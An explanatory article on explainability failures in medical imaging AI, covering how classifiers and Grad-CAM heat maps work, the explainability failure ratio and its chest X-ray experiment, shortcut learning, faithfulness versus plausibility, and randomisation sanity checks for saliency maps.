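# Explainability failure: correct AI diagnoses with explanations that do not justify them

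## What does it mean for an AI diagnosis to come with an explanation?

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to help read mammograms, find lung nodules and flag bleeding in the brain, and some of these systems give an explanation along with their answer. Suppose a system correctly labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia", an infection of the lung. It also displays a heat map, an overlay whose warm colours are meant to show which parts of the image influenced the answer. The warm colours lie over the patient's shoulder, which gives no reason to diagnose a lung infection. Venugopal et al. (2020) named this kind of case an explainability failure, in which the classification is correct but the explanation does not justify it.

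The example is invented, but there are similar real cases. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and found that the heat maps frequently highlighted the shoulder region. In a blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, the physician John Zech described a network that gave one X-ray a 5% chance of pneumonia. This was high for the collection, where only 1.2% of X-rays carried the diagnosis, and it placed the X-ray at the 97.5th percentile. The signs of possible infection were mostly in the lower right lung, but the heat map attributed the prediction to the bottom edges of the picture. It also showed that two of the most worrying patches of lung had lowered the predicted chance of pneumonia.

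### How an image classifier is trained and tested

A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into categories. The classifiers that read medical images are mostly neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training on examples sets the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, called parameters. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a fairly typical network, with a standard design called DenseNet-121 and about seven million parameters. The network took an X-ray shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels and gave a score between 0 and 1 for pneumonia, plus scores for eight other findings.

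Training requires images with known answers, or labels. The network computes a score for each image, a formula called the loss measures how far that score is from the label, and the training program adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. Zech and colleagues had 158,323 X-rays from three American institutions, too many to reread by hand, so most of their labels came from reports that radiologists had already written. For X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), software had searched the reports for statements that a disease was present. For those from Mount Sinai Hospital, the team labelled 405 reports by hand and trained a second program to label the rest. Each of these labels is a single yes or no for the whole image and doesn't record where the pneumonia is, so the loss cannot depend on its location.

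A network can do well on the images it was trained on just by fitting them closely, so developers hold some images back. Zech and colleagues used 70% of the NIH and Mount Sinai patients for training, 10% for tuning and the remaining 20% for testing. They used the tuning group to decide when to stop training. They split by patient because two X-rays of the same person are not independent tests. Machine-learning researchers often call the tuning images the "validation set", whereas a clinical "validation study" usually means the final test. *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies*, which covers networks for cancer diagnosis, found that half of the studies documented two groups or fewer, so their published results may describe performance on tuning or even training images.

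The final test compares the system's answers with a reference standard, the best available determination of who has the disease. Medicine evaluates any diagnostic test this way, and the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* (2015) is written for studies of this design. Reference standards vary a good deal in quality. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two classifiers on NIH X-rays and tested them against three kinds of label: labels mined from reports at NIH, the consensus of three or five radiologists for X-rays from Stanford, and the consensus of five for X-rays from Hanoi. Pneumonia is hard to diagnose from X-rays even for a panel of experts because, as Zech and colleagues point out, signs on the X-ray are necessary for the diagnosis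 but not sufficient, and doctors also rely on the patient's symptoms.

To turn a score into a yes or no, someone has to choose a threshold. The system answers "pneumonia" for every score above it. With invented counts for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia, the result might look like this:

| | Has pneumonia | Does not have pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| System answers "pneumonia" | 80 true positives | 90 false positives |
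| System answers "no pneumonia" | 20 false negatives | 810 true negatives |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it clears, here 810 out of 900, or 90%. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 89%. Accuracy is a poor guide when a disease is uncommon, because a program that always answered "no pneumonia" would be right for 90% of these patients. The model in *Pneumonia Detection on Chest X-Rays Derived from a U-Net Segmentation Model* (2026) also had a much higher accuracy than sensitivity. It flagged 431 of 823 positive images and cleared 1,672 of 1,845 negative ones, for a sensitivity of 52% and a specificity of 91%. Its accuracy was 79%, even though calling every image negative would have scored 69%.

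Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Zech and colleagues wanted to imitate a screening programme, so they set thresholds that would catch 95% of pneumonia cases. At that setting, a network trained and tested at Mount Sinai had a specificity of 43%. The threshold can be far from 0.5. Venugopal et al. used 0.06 for one of their classifiers because it gave the best overall agreement with the reference standard, while *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* used 0.5 for all ten of its models to make them easier to compare.

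The most common summary measure, the AUC, doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The Mount Sinai network had an AUC of 0.802.

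Since the AUC depends only on how scores are ranked, it can stay high even when a given threshold fails. One of the classifiers that Chapagai and colleagues tested had an AUC above 0.82 for oedema (fluid in the lungs) on X-rays from Stanford. At the threshold tuned on NIH images, its sensitivity was 42% at NIH and under 1% at Stanford. The reference standard also affects the AUC. The same classifier's average AUC rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi, which the team considers consistent with cleaner labels.

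Sensitivity, specificity and AUC are case-level metrics, calculated by comparing one answer per image with one label per image. The X-ray with the highlighted shoulder counts as a true positive, just as it would if the heat map had covered the infected lung.

### The forms an explanation takes

Heat maps, also called saliency maps, are the most widely used form of explanation in radiology, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Aktas, Durak and colleagues, 2026), a review for practising physicians. One of the most common ways to make them is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced for ordinary photographs.

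Grad-CAM relies on the structure of a convolutional network. Each layer of such a network passes small pattern detectors over the picture and records how strongly each pattern occurs at each place. The record for one pattern is a feature map. By the last convolutional layer these maps are coarse grids, 14 by 14 cells in some of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used and 7 by 7 in the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues. The procedure then runs as follows:

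1. Pass the X-ray through the network and take the raw score *y* for one finding, say pneumonia, before its conversion into a probability.
2. For every cell of every feature map, compute the gradient: how much *y* would change if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over all *Z* cells of a map. This gives map *k* its weight, αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*), where *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the value in row *i* and column *j*.
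4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together cell by cell, and replace negative totals with zero: *L*(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)).
5. Stretch the grid to the size of the X-ray and colour it.

Suppose there are only two feature maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where the maps hold 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 and lights up. A cell where they hold 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which becomes zero, so the cell stays dark. Because negative values become zero, the picture shows only evidence in favour of the finding.

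Each finding has its own map, so one X-ray can yield a map for pneumonia and a different one for an enlarged heart. The maps are blurry. On a 7 by 7 grid, each cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels, a seventh of the picture's width, and Zech warns in the post that the coloured area may be wider than the feature that produced it. The maps also show only location. In an example from Selvaraju and colleagues, the map falls on the cat in a photograph, but it remains unclear why the network chose "tiger cat". *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes at least eight later variants, most of which change how the weights are set.

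Two other methods, LIME and SHAP, can also make heat maps. LIME hides patches of the image in many combinations, records how the score changes, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP divides the score among the inputs using a rule from game theory for splitting a payoff fairly among players. Both methods also work on inputs other than images. For a system that also takes in a patient's records, the explanation can be a list of influential variables. It might show, for instance, that fever and a high white-cell count raised the pneumonia score and that normal blood oxygen lowered it.

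A box or marker gives a more definite location than a heat map because it has an edge, so a radiologist can check whether the abnormality lies inside it.

A written rationale is the set of reasons a language model states for its answer. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, can write one for a scan. For example, a model might write that the right lower lung shows a patchy white area and the patient has a fever, which together suggest pneumonia. Unlike a coloured patch on the scan, a rationale can name the kind of abnormality and connect it to the diagnosis.

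In some less common forms of explanation, the system may retrieve similar past cases for comparison or generate a version of the image that would have changed its answer. Concept-based methods test whether a feature radiologists have a name for, such as the spiky margin of a lung nodule, tends to raise the score.

### Computed after the answer, or trained into the model

Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP are post-hoc methods, which means they run on a trained classifier and leave its answers unchanged. Grad-CAM needs no retraining, so a developer can add it to an existing network of a suitable type. The training loss of an ordinary classifier depends only on how well it predicts the label, so it doesn't reward maps that highlight the disease.

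A detector, unlike a classifier, is trained to locate findings. Radiologists draw boxes on its training images, and the loss increases when the detector puts a box in the wrong place. Venugopal et al. compared a pneumonia detector that draws boxes around suspicious areas of lung with a classifier for 14 findings that had Grad-CAM-style heat maps added. Labels can come from existing reports, but boxes take expert time to draw, which limits how many X-rays have them. In the NIH test set that Chapagai and colleagues used, 171 of 21,834 X-rays had boxes.

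Even when a model has been trained to draw boxes, a box may not explain the diagnosis that comes with it. In the pneumonia system that Venugopal et al. tested, a group of five models draws the boxes, and a separate component decides whether the whole image shows pneumonia. The U-Net model described earlier instead derives its diagnosis from the regions it marks, so a positive diagnosis and a marked region occur together. The form of its training data also affects the shape of those regions. The model learned from rectangles, and it tends to mark compact, rounded blobs where a radiologist would see an irregular patch.

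Written rationales fit neither group neatly. A language model writes a rationale much as it writes any other text, with no step like the gradient calculation in Grad-CAM, which works directly on the network's internal values. Prototype models, by contrast, score a new image by its resemblance to example patches learned in training, so the comparison shown to the reader is part of the calculation.

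### What people want from an explanation

A doctor may want to check the system's answer. Aktas and colleagues imagine a pathology report that reads only "Malignant, confidence: 94%", and observe that few doctors could base a high-stakes decision on it. Radiologists remain professionally accountable for their judgement, and they need something to compare with their own reading of the image before they accept or reject the system's answer. The highlighted shoulder gives them no grounds for the diagnosis.

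Often the aim is more practical. Somebody needs to find the lesion, the abnormal area itself, to examine it closely, measure it, compare it with last year's scan or biopsy it. A radiologist using a box this way may not care how the network arrived at its score, provided the box is in the right place.

Explanations are also supposed to help people catch errors. According to Chapagai and colleagues, displaying heat maps in the clinic assumes that a reader will notice when the model relies on the wrong part of the image. If a system reports a collapsed lung but its heat map highlights only the chest tube that doctors inserted to treat one, the reader can discount the report. Developers also check for this problem across many images before a system is used on patients. In Zech's examples, the heat maps gave positive weight to the word "PORTABLE" on the film, a label for X-rays taken at the bedside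 of patients too ill to go to the machine. Features like this, which help predict disease but aren't evidence of it, are called shortcuts.

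## How is an explainability failure defined and counted?

Venugopal, Takhar and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical Explainability Failure (CEF) & Explainability Failure Ratio (EFR)*, formally define an explainability failure as a case in which the classification matches the reference standard but the explanation is "inadequate to explain" it. They set out to test an assumption usually made in validation studies, that when an algorithm and a radiologist reach the same answer, they reach it for the same reason. The five researchers, based at an imaging research centre in New Delhi, posted the work as a preprint in August 2020, and the *Journal of Medical Systems* published it in March 2022.

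"Inadequate" could mean many things, so in practice the definition depends on the two tests that come with it.

### The two tests

The evaluator first checks whether the algorithm's heat map or box falls on the abnormality, which a radiologist has already marked with a box or an outline. If it does, the case passes. If the algorithm has marked something else, a medical expert looks for a logical reason why that feature might still support the diagnosis. The case counts as an explainability failure only if the expert finds none.

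Venugopal and colleagues imagine two algorithms that sort brain MRI scans into normal scans and scans with an infarct, an area of tissue that has died because its blood supply failed. Radiologists have outlined the dead tissue on each scan. The first algorithm's heat maps cover the outlined areas, so its cases pass at once. The second algorithm's heat maps highlight a blocked blood vessel instead. An expert accepts this explanation because a blocked vessel can cause an infarct, and a radiologist who saw one would have good reason to look for dead tissue beyond it. Under a comparison of locations alone, these cases would have counted as failures. If the heat map had highlighted the patient's eye socket, the expert would have rejected the explanation, and the correct diagnosis would have counted as an explainability failure.

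The same problem comes up on chest X-rays. A dense patch in the lung may be consolidation, in which fluid or pus fills the air spaces, or a collapsed part of the lung. Radiologists cannot always tell which it is from the patch alone, so they also check whether the lung has lost volume and whether the windpipe has shifted. A heat map that highlights the windpipe would fall outside a box drawn around the patch but could still show relevant evidence. The group therefore objects to using "localization" and "explainability" interchangeably, as an earlier study of heat maps had done.

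The second test is much harder to standardise than the first. The expert already knows that the diagnosis is correct and is looking for a way to connect it to the marked feature, and an inventive reader could connect many features of a chest X-ray to pneumonia. Under the paper's method, the expert reasons both from the explanation to the observations that would prove it and from the observations back to an explanation, but the paper gives no standard for how strong the connection has to be.

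*Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of how explanations affect people classifying chest X-rays, had three radiologists rate the clinical correctness of each explanation from 1 to 7. It separately recorded whether the AI's advice was right. A scale can record doubtful cases, and using several raters lets researchers measure how often they disagree.

### Why the failure is "clinical"

The full name of the concept is *clinical* explainability failure. Some algorithms may detect features too subtle for people to see. Venugopal and colleagues mention systems that predict breast cancer or dementia years before radiologists can see either on an image. An expert who examined such a system's heat map might find no reason for the marked area even if it did contain a sign of disease.

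The word "clinical" in the definition makes current medical knowledge the benchmark. A failure therefore means that a competent clinician can't see how the explanation supports the answer. This is a weaker claim than saying the algorithm had no good grounds, but it still matters in a hospital, where the person reading the heat map has only clinical knowledge to judge it by.

### The ratio

The explainability failure ratio, or EFR, is the share of true positives that are explainability failures:

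EFR = explainability failures among true positives ÷ all true positives

If a system correctly flags 80 patients with pneumonia and its explanation fails in 8 of them, the EFR is 10%.

Venugopal and colleagues define the failure for correct answers about "the presence or absence of a pathology", which includes true negatives. The EFR leaves those out because a radiologist can't draw a box around a disease that isn't there. It therefore doesn't count cases where a system clears a healthy patient for a bad reason, for instance because the X-ray lacks the marker of a portable machine. The EFR also excludes false positives and missed cases.

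*Right for the Right Reason* (2020), a paper on ordinary image classifiers that appeared a month before the preprint, similarly limits its measure to correctly classified images. It scores how much of the highlighted explanation falls inside the object's outline, then averages the scores across those images. It has no equivalent of the second test, so a highlighted area outside the object always counts against the classifier.

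### The chest X-ray experiment

Venugopal and colleagues tried out the ratio by running two existing models on 611 frontal chest X-rays. Of these, 157 showed consolidation, 189 were normal and 265 showed other abnormalities. A radiologist with ten years' experience of chest imaging labelled every X-ray, and those with consolidation also had boxes around the affected areas.

One model was the box-drawing pneumonia detector described earlier, which had won a 2018 competition run by the Radiological Society of North America. The other was M.CheXNeXt, a classifier with heat maps and an open-source copy of a Stanford model. To compare the two, the group converted each heat map into a box large enough to cover it.

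A matching program then took each box the radiologist had drawn and searched for the nearest overlapping box from the model. Any overlap with one of the model's three highest-scoring boxes counted as a match. If one box lay entirely inside the other, the program recorded a perfect match. If a radiologist's box had no match, the case went to a radiologist for the second test.

The table shows the paper's counts, along with confidence intervals that the paper doesn't give. The intervals use the Wilson method, which is standard for proportions from small samples.

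| | Detector with boxes | Classifier with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays with consolidation | 157 | 157 |
| True positives | 90 | 120 |
| Sensitivity | 57% | 76% |
| Explainability failures | 2 | 16 |
| EFR | 2.2% | 13.3% |
| 95% confidence interval for the EFR | 0.6% to 7.7% | 8.4% to 20.6% |
| Justified detections | 88 | 104 |
| Justified detections as a share of all 157 | 56% | 66% |

Venugopal and colleagues call the detector's ratio "significantly lower" but report no statistical test. The difference does look too large to be chance, since Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions, gives a p-value of about 0.005. But that calculation treats the two groups of true positives as separate patients. The groups contain 90 and 120 of the same 157 X-rays, so at least 53 X-rays are in both. A proper paired test would need the results for each X-ray.

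The detector's EFR depends on two cases, so it is much less certain than the existence of a gap. If the radiologist had changed one verdict, the EFR would have been 1.1% or 3.3%.

### Reading the ratio together with sensitivity

Venugopal and colleagues suggest from these figures that the detector is the more explainable model. This is right in the narrow sense that a radiologist could make sense of more of its correct answers. But the detector missed 67 of the 157 patients with consolidation, while the classifier missed 37.

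Subtracting the failures from the true positives shows how many patients got both a correct answer and an acceptable explanation. The detector has 90 − 2 = 88 of these and the classifier has 120 − 16 = 104. The model with the worse ratio therefore gave 16 more justified detections. The same comparison works as a rate:

sensitivity counting justified detections only = sensitivity × (1 − EFR)

This comes to 56% for the detector and 66% for the classifier. The classifier would have matched the detector if it had had 32 failures, twice its actual number, which would be an EFR of 27%. With only 157 patients, though, the classifier's lead is uncertain. An interval for the difference that ignores the pairing runs from about 1 point in the detector's favour to 21 points in the classifier's.

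Used alone, the EFR can favor a model that flags few patients. A model that flagged only the most obvious case of consolidation, and marked it correctly, would have an EFR of 0% but be useless. A milder form of this bias may have affected the experiment. The classifier found at least 30 patients whom the detector missed, and if their consolidation was faint or unusual, it was probably also harder to mark. The two models' EFRs would then partly reflect which patients each model flagged. Comparing the models on the patients they both flagged would remove this problem.

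The choice of threshold affects the ratio for the same reason. The threshold was 0.28 for the detector and 0.06 for the classifier. A higher threshold would have removed some true positives from each model's count, but the number of failures might not have fallen in proportion.

The paper gives no false positive counts for either model. The comparison is incomplete without them because a model can find more patients by flagging more people.

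### What the matching rules let through

Converting heat maps into boxes is probably the weakest step. Suppose a heat map has one bright spot on the left shoulder and another at the bottom right corner of the X-ray. The smallest box covering both spots spans most of the chest, so it will contain almost any patch of consolidation. The matching program will then record a perfect match even if neither spot touches the patch.

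Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, measured how large such boxes get. One classifier in the study had the same basic design as M.CheXNeXt, and Qiu drew a box around every part of the heat map above half its brightness range. The typical box had four times the area of the radiologist's box for Grad-CAM, and nearly eight times for an older method, class activation mapping. Since the radiologists' boxes covered about 8% of the image, a typical Grad-CAM box would cover roughly a third of it. M.CheXNeXt used a sharper variant called guided Grad-CAM, so its boxes may have been smaller, or larger if stray pixels lit up far apart.

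Large boxes often overlap the target by chance. Qiu tested this by keeping each predicted box the same size and moving it elsewhere, for example to the centre of the image. The test used somewhat smaller boxes, drawn around only the largest bright region, and counted a hit when the area shared with the target box was at least 10% of the total area the two boxes covered. Averaged over eight findings, the Grad-CAM boxes hit the target 53% of the time, and the best of the moved boxes for each finding hit it 36% of the time. Venugopal and colleagues accepted any overlap, which would count more chance hits.

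The rules also favored the detector by giving it up to three chances to overlap the radiologist's box and not penalizing extra boxes on healthy lung. But they were strict about missed patches. If a patient had two patches of consolidation and the model marked only one, the case went to the second test, where the outcome depended on the radiologist.

The paper reports how many cases failed in the end, but not how many failed the first test and were then excused, so we don't know how much the second test changed the results. The EFR in this experiment is little more than a count of misplaced boxes if the radiologist excused very few cases, but it depends heavily on one person's judgement if the radiologist excused many. A single radiologist also provided the labels, and the paper reports no second opinion on them or on the verdicts.

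The comparison is also hard to interpret because only the detector had been trained to mark the right place. The experiment changes the model, the training data and the form of explanation at once, so it can't show which of them produced the gap between 2.2% and 13.3%.

### Later use of the idea

No later study seems to have reported an EFR for another system or revised the two tests. The group put the X-rays on GitHub, along with the boxes from the models and the radiologist, so other researchers could repeat the count with stricter rules.

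Researchers have continued to measure something close to the first test under other names. Chapagai and colleagues checked whether the brightest point of each Grad-CAM heat map fell inside the area that radiologists outlined. Among outlined findings that the model correctly flagged on X-rays from Stanford, the point was inside the outline 69% of the time for a convolutional network and 15% for a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches. The remaining 31% and 85% would fail the first test of Venugopal and colleagues. Some might pass the second test, which the study did not include.

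The convolutional network in that study has the same basic design as M.CheXNeXt. If 31% of M.CheXNeXt's 120 true positives had failed, it would have had about 82 justified detections, fewer than the detector's 88. This comparison is rough because the two studies cover different findings and hospitals, but it suggests that a stricter matching rule could reverse the two models' ranking.

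## Is the model at fault, or the explanation?

The vision transformer that Chapagai and colleagues tested put its brightest point outside the radiologists' outline far more often than their convolutional network did. The transformer may have relied on the wrong parts of the X-rays. But Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, so its maps may not have accurately shown what the transformer was using. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026), which compares networks that classify brain tumours on MRI, raises the same question. Its three vision transformers put 33% to 42% of their Grad-CAM energy (the map's total brightness) in the outer tenth of the image, which contains the border and background, compared with less than 4% for the convolutional networks.

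When a model's diagnosis is correct but its explanation makes no sense to a clinician, the explanation may accurately show that the diagnosis depended on something in the image that does not justify it. The diagnosis may instead have depended on good evidence that the explanation shows badly, or on a real sign of disease that clinicians do not yet recognise.

### Three causes of the same failure

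A heat map can accurately show that a model relied on a bad reason, such as the chest tube mentioned earlier. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* that a tube on an X-ray implies a pneumothorax (air trapped around a collapsed lung). A network can therefore learn to look for the tube. Its diagnosis is correct for patients who already have a tube, but they need it least. The model may miss an untreated pneumothorax because the patient has no tube. A hospital shouldn't use this model to find new cases until developers have retrained it and tested it on patients without tubes. Switching to another heat map method might only hide the problem.

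*Accurate Explanation Model for Image Classifiers using Class Association Embedding* (2024) describes a classifier that had a good reason for its diagnosis but was given a bad explanation. The classifier read optical coherence tomography scans, which doctors mostly use to see the retina in cross-section. The explanation method, LIME, marked a spot completely outside the tissue. When the researchers masked that spot, the classifier's predicted probability fell but its answer stayed the same. When they masked the actual lesion, the probability fell sharply and the answer changed. The classifier had depended mainly on the lesion, so a doctor who rejected its diagnosis because of the LIME map would have made a mistake. A hospital could keep this classifier, if it passed its other tests, and replace LIME. The example isn't completely clear-cut, though, because the spot outside the tissue did have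 some effect on the probability.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives broader evidence that explanation methods can be at fault. In its tests on MRI scans with artificial lesions in known positions, five common heat map methods produced noisy maps that only occasionally lined up with the lesions. This counts against the methods if the classifier was using the lesions, which is more likely when researchers control what the images contain.

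Unrecognised signs of disease are harder to document. *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (Räz and Beisbart, 2022) discusses the philosopher Emily Sullivan's argument that a model for melanoma, a skin cancer, can discover new visual patterns that correlate highly with disease. Suppose such a model correctly flags a mole, and its heat map highlights a faint texture in the nearby skin that means nothing to dermatologists. The texture could be a real sign or a shortcut, such as an effect of the lighting in a clinic that photographs mostly suspicious moles. Nobody could tell which from one image, so a dermatologist can't use the map as grounds for the diagnosis. Researchers can test whether the texture still predicts melanoma in photographs from other clinics.

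*LAYER* (2025) includes early checks of this kind. It scores how much each layer of tissue in an ultrasound scan matters to a model that predicts myofascial pain, which arises in muscle and the connective tissue around it. When the researchers replaced the model's learned weights with random numbers, the scores dropped significantly, so the scores depended on what the model had learned. They then tested whether each layer's score was associated with pain on the scanned side of the back. Such an association is weak evidence for a new sign, because the scores come from a model already trained to predict the pain. Direct measurements of the tissue would be more convincing.

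### Faithfulness, plausibility and clinical correctness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that researchers often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Fool Me Once?* adds a third, explanation correctness, which is how clinically and factually correct the explanation's information is. An explanation can have any one of these properties without the others.

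| Property | Question | How to check it | Example of a failure on a chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the explanation show what the answer depended on? | Experiments on the model | The model relied on the word "PORTABLE", but the heat map highlights the lung |
| Plausibility | Do readers find the explanation convincing? | Ask the readers | The heat map highlights the shoulder |
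| Clinical correctness | Is the medical information in the explanation true? | Experts compare it with the scan | A written rationale describes fluid in a clear lung |

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. They also advise against using human labels as the standard. Comparing a heat map with a radiologist's outline tests whether the map matches what the model should have used, which may differ from what it did use. Both tests behind the EFR depend on a radiologist's judgement, so the EFR measures something close to clinical correctness and does not directly measure faithfulness.

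*Fool Me Once?* calls a case "confusing" when the AI's answer is right but the explanation's correctness rating is below the median, a category that resembles an explainability failure. The category is useful for comparing how people respond to better and worse explanations, but it can't show how common bad explanations are, since about half of any set of ratings will fall below its own median.

A useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People could make better decisions by using the highlights to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the highlights wouldn't show what the answers depended on.

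They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Because every explanation loses information by simplifying the model, a determined critic can nearly always find an input where the explanation is wrong. For a hospital, it matters more whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model and kind of scan.

### A convincing explanation over a bad reason

Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from the marker of a portable X-ray machine, but its heat map covers the infected lung. The diagnosis is correct and the explanation looks sensible, so the case passes the first test of Venugopal and colleagues and nobody looks further. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and a judge believes the accompanying explanation truly describes how the program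 reached that prediction.

A heat map can highlight a lesion for reasons unrelated to the model's evidence. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) gives the structure of the image, the way software prepares it and the built-in tendencies of the network's design as possible reasons. Arun and colleagues showed something similar with a baseline that used no classifier. They averaged the pneumonia boxes that experts had drawn on the training and tuning X-rays, and used the average as the heat map for every test patient. It located pneumonia better than seven of the eight methods they tested, although it couldn't show why a network had flagged a particular patient.

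A map can also correctly show part of the evidence but leave out the rest. In an example from *Signature Activation* (2023), Grad-CAM highlighted only the patches that contained lesions, even though the classifier also used other parts of the image.

Because of these cases, the share of correct answers that rest on bad reasons could be higher or lower than the EFR. In the earlier example, 8 of the 80 true positives were explainability failures, an EFR of 10%. If the network had relied on the portable marker in 12 of the other 72 cases while the map covered the lung, the EFR would still be 10%. Some of the 8 failures might also be good reasons that the map showed badly.

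### How a published typology divides explanation failures

In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) sort failures by whether they arise in the system or in the user. System-specific failures include contradictory explanations and misleading ones, where the prediction is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful. Contradictions can occur within one explanation, between explanations of similar cases, or between methods such as LIME and SHAP. User-specific failures occur when the explanation is in a format the user didn't want, conflicts with an expert's knowledge, or triggers a cognitive bias.

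In this typology, the misplaced LIME spot on the retinal scan and a convincing map that hides a shortcut are both misleading explanations. The highlighted chest tube and the unfamiliar skin texture would both be "counterintuitive" explanations, which the typology attributes to the user. That fits the skin texture, and Bove and colleagues say counterintuitive explanations are not necessarily failures and can lead to discoveries. It fits the chest tube less well, because the fault there is in the model. The typology has no separate category for a model that gives the right answer for a bad reason, since it counts a model as faulty only when its prediction is wrong. It does mention that counterintuitive explanations can help people fix problems in the system.

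Bove and colleagues also treat methods with a fixed formula, including gradient-based heat maps, as faithful by design. But a program can compute the formula perfectly and still produce a map that has little to do with what the model learned.

### Randomisation tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two tests of whether a heat map depends on the model at all. In the weight test, they made a heat map with a trained network, then replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting at the output. After each replacement, they made a new map and measured how similar it was to the original. A network with random weights has lost everything it learned, so a faithful map should change a great deal.

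The label test involved training a new network on the same images with their labels shuffled. The network reached over 95% accuracy on the training images by memorising their labels, but did no better than guessing on new images. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same heat maps as one trained on the correct diagnoses, those maps could not explain how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

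Grad-CAM passed both tests, as did plain gradients, which show how much the score would change with each pixel. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. In the weight test, maps from these two methods stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomised. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model.

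Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its result depended on the measure. The correlation between the signed values in the maps from before and after randomisation fell to zero almost at once. Someone judging by eye would have missed this change, because the outline of a bird stayed visible even after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers.

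Venugopal and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM to produce the maps for their chest X-ray classifier. If those maps mostly traced outlines, we could learn little about the classifier's reasons from either its 16 failures or its 104 justified detections.

However, when Arun and colleagues ran the weight test on chest X-rays, Guided Grad-CAM passed. A method passed if its map from the fully randomised network resembled the original map less than the maps of two randomly chosen X-rays resembled each other. Five of the eight methods failed for pneumothorax, and two failed for pneumonia. Plain gradients failed for pneumothorax but passed for pneumonia. Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed for both. XRAI, which highlights whole regions, failed for both. It was the best of the eight at locating either condition, so a radiologist would probably have found its maps the most convincing.

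### Objections and newer tests

Some failures in the weight test may come from the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) note that an image of a single handwritten digit contains nothing else to highlight, so the map might cover the digit with or without trained weights. They built tasks in which the right area was known and easy to miss. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the relevant photograph when applied to the trained network, but highlighted both when applied to one with random weights. It did as well as plain gradients. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad.

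Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic problem with testing explanation maps by randomising a network's weights. The test rewards maps for changing, and random noise changes completely every time, so a useless noisy map can get an excellent score. The test can also penalise a faithful map. If the early layers of a network don't respond to part of an image, that part stays irrelevant after the later layers are randomised, and an accurate map should stay dark there before and after. Guided Backpropagation did badly in the randomisation test but clearly beat several gradient methods when the researchers covered the highlighted areas and measured the effect on the network's output. Binder and colleagues therefore reject the test as a way to rank methods.

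The randomisation test is still useful for catching maps that don't depend on the model. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* (2026) randomised the last block of several networks, which changed the predicted class for between a third and two thirds of the images. Maps from a method called LeGrad barely changed, with correlations above 0.93, so they can't be showing what the decision depended on. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such tests necessary but not sufficient.

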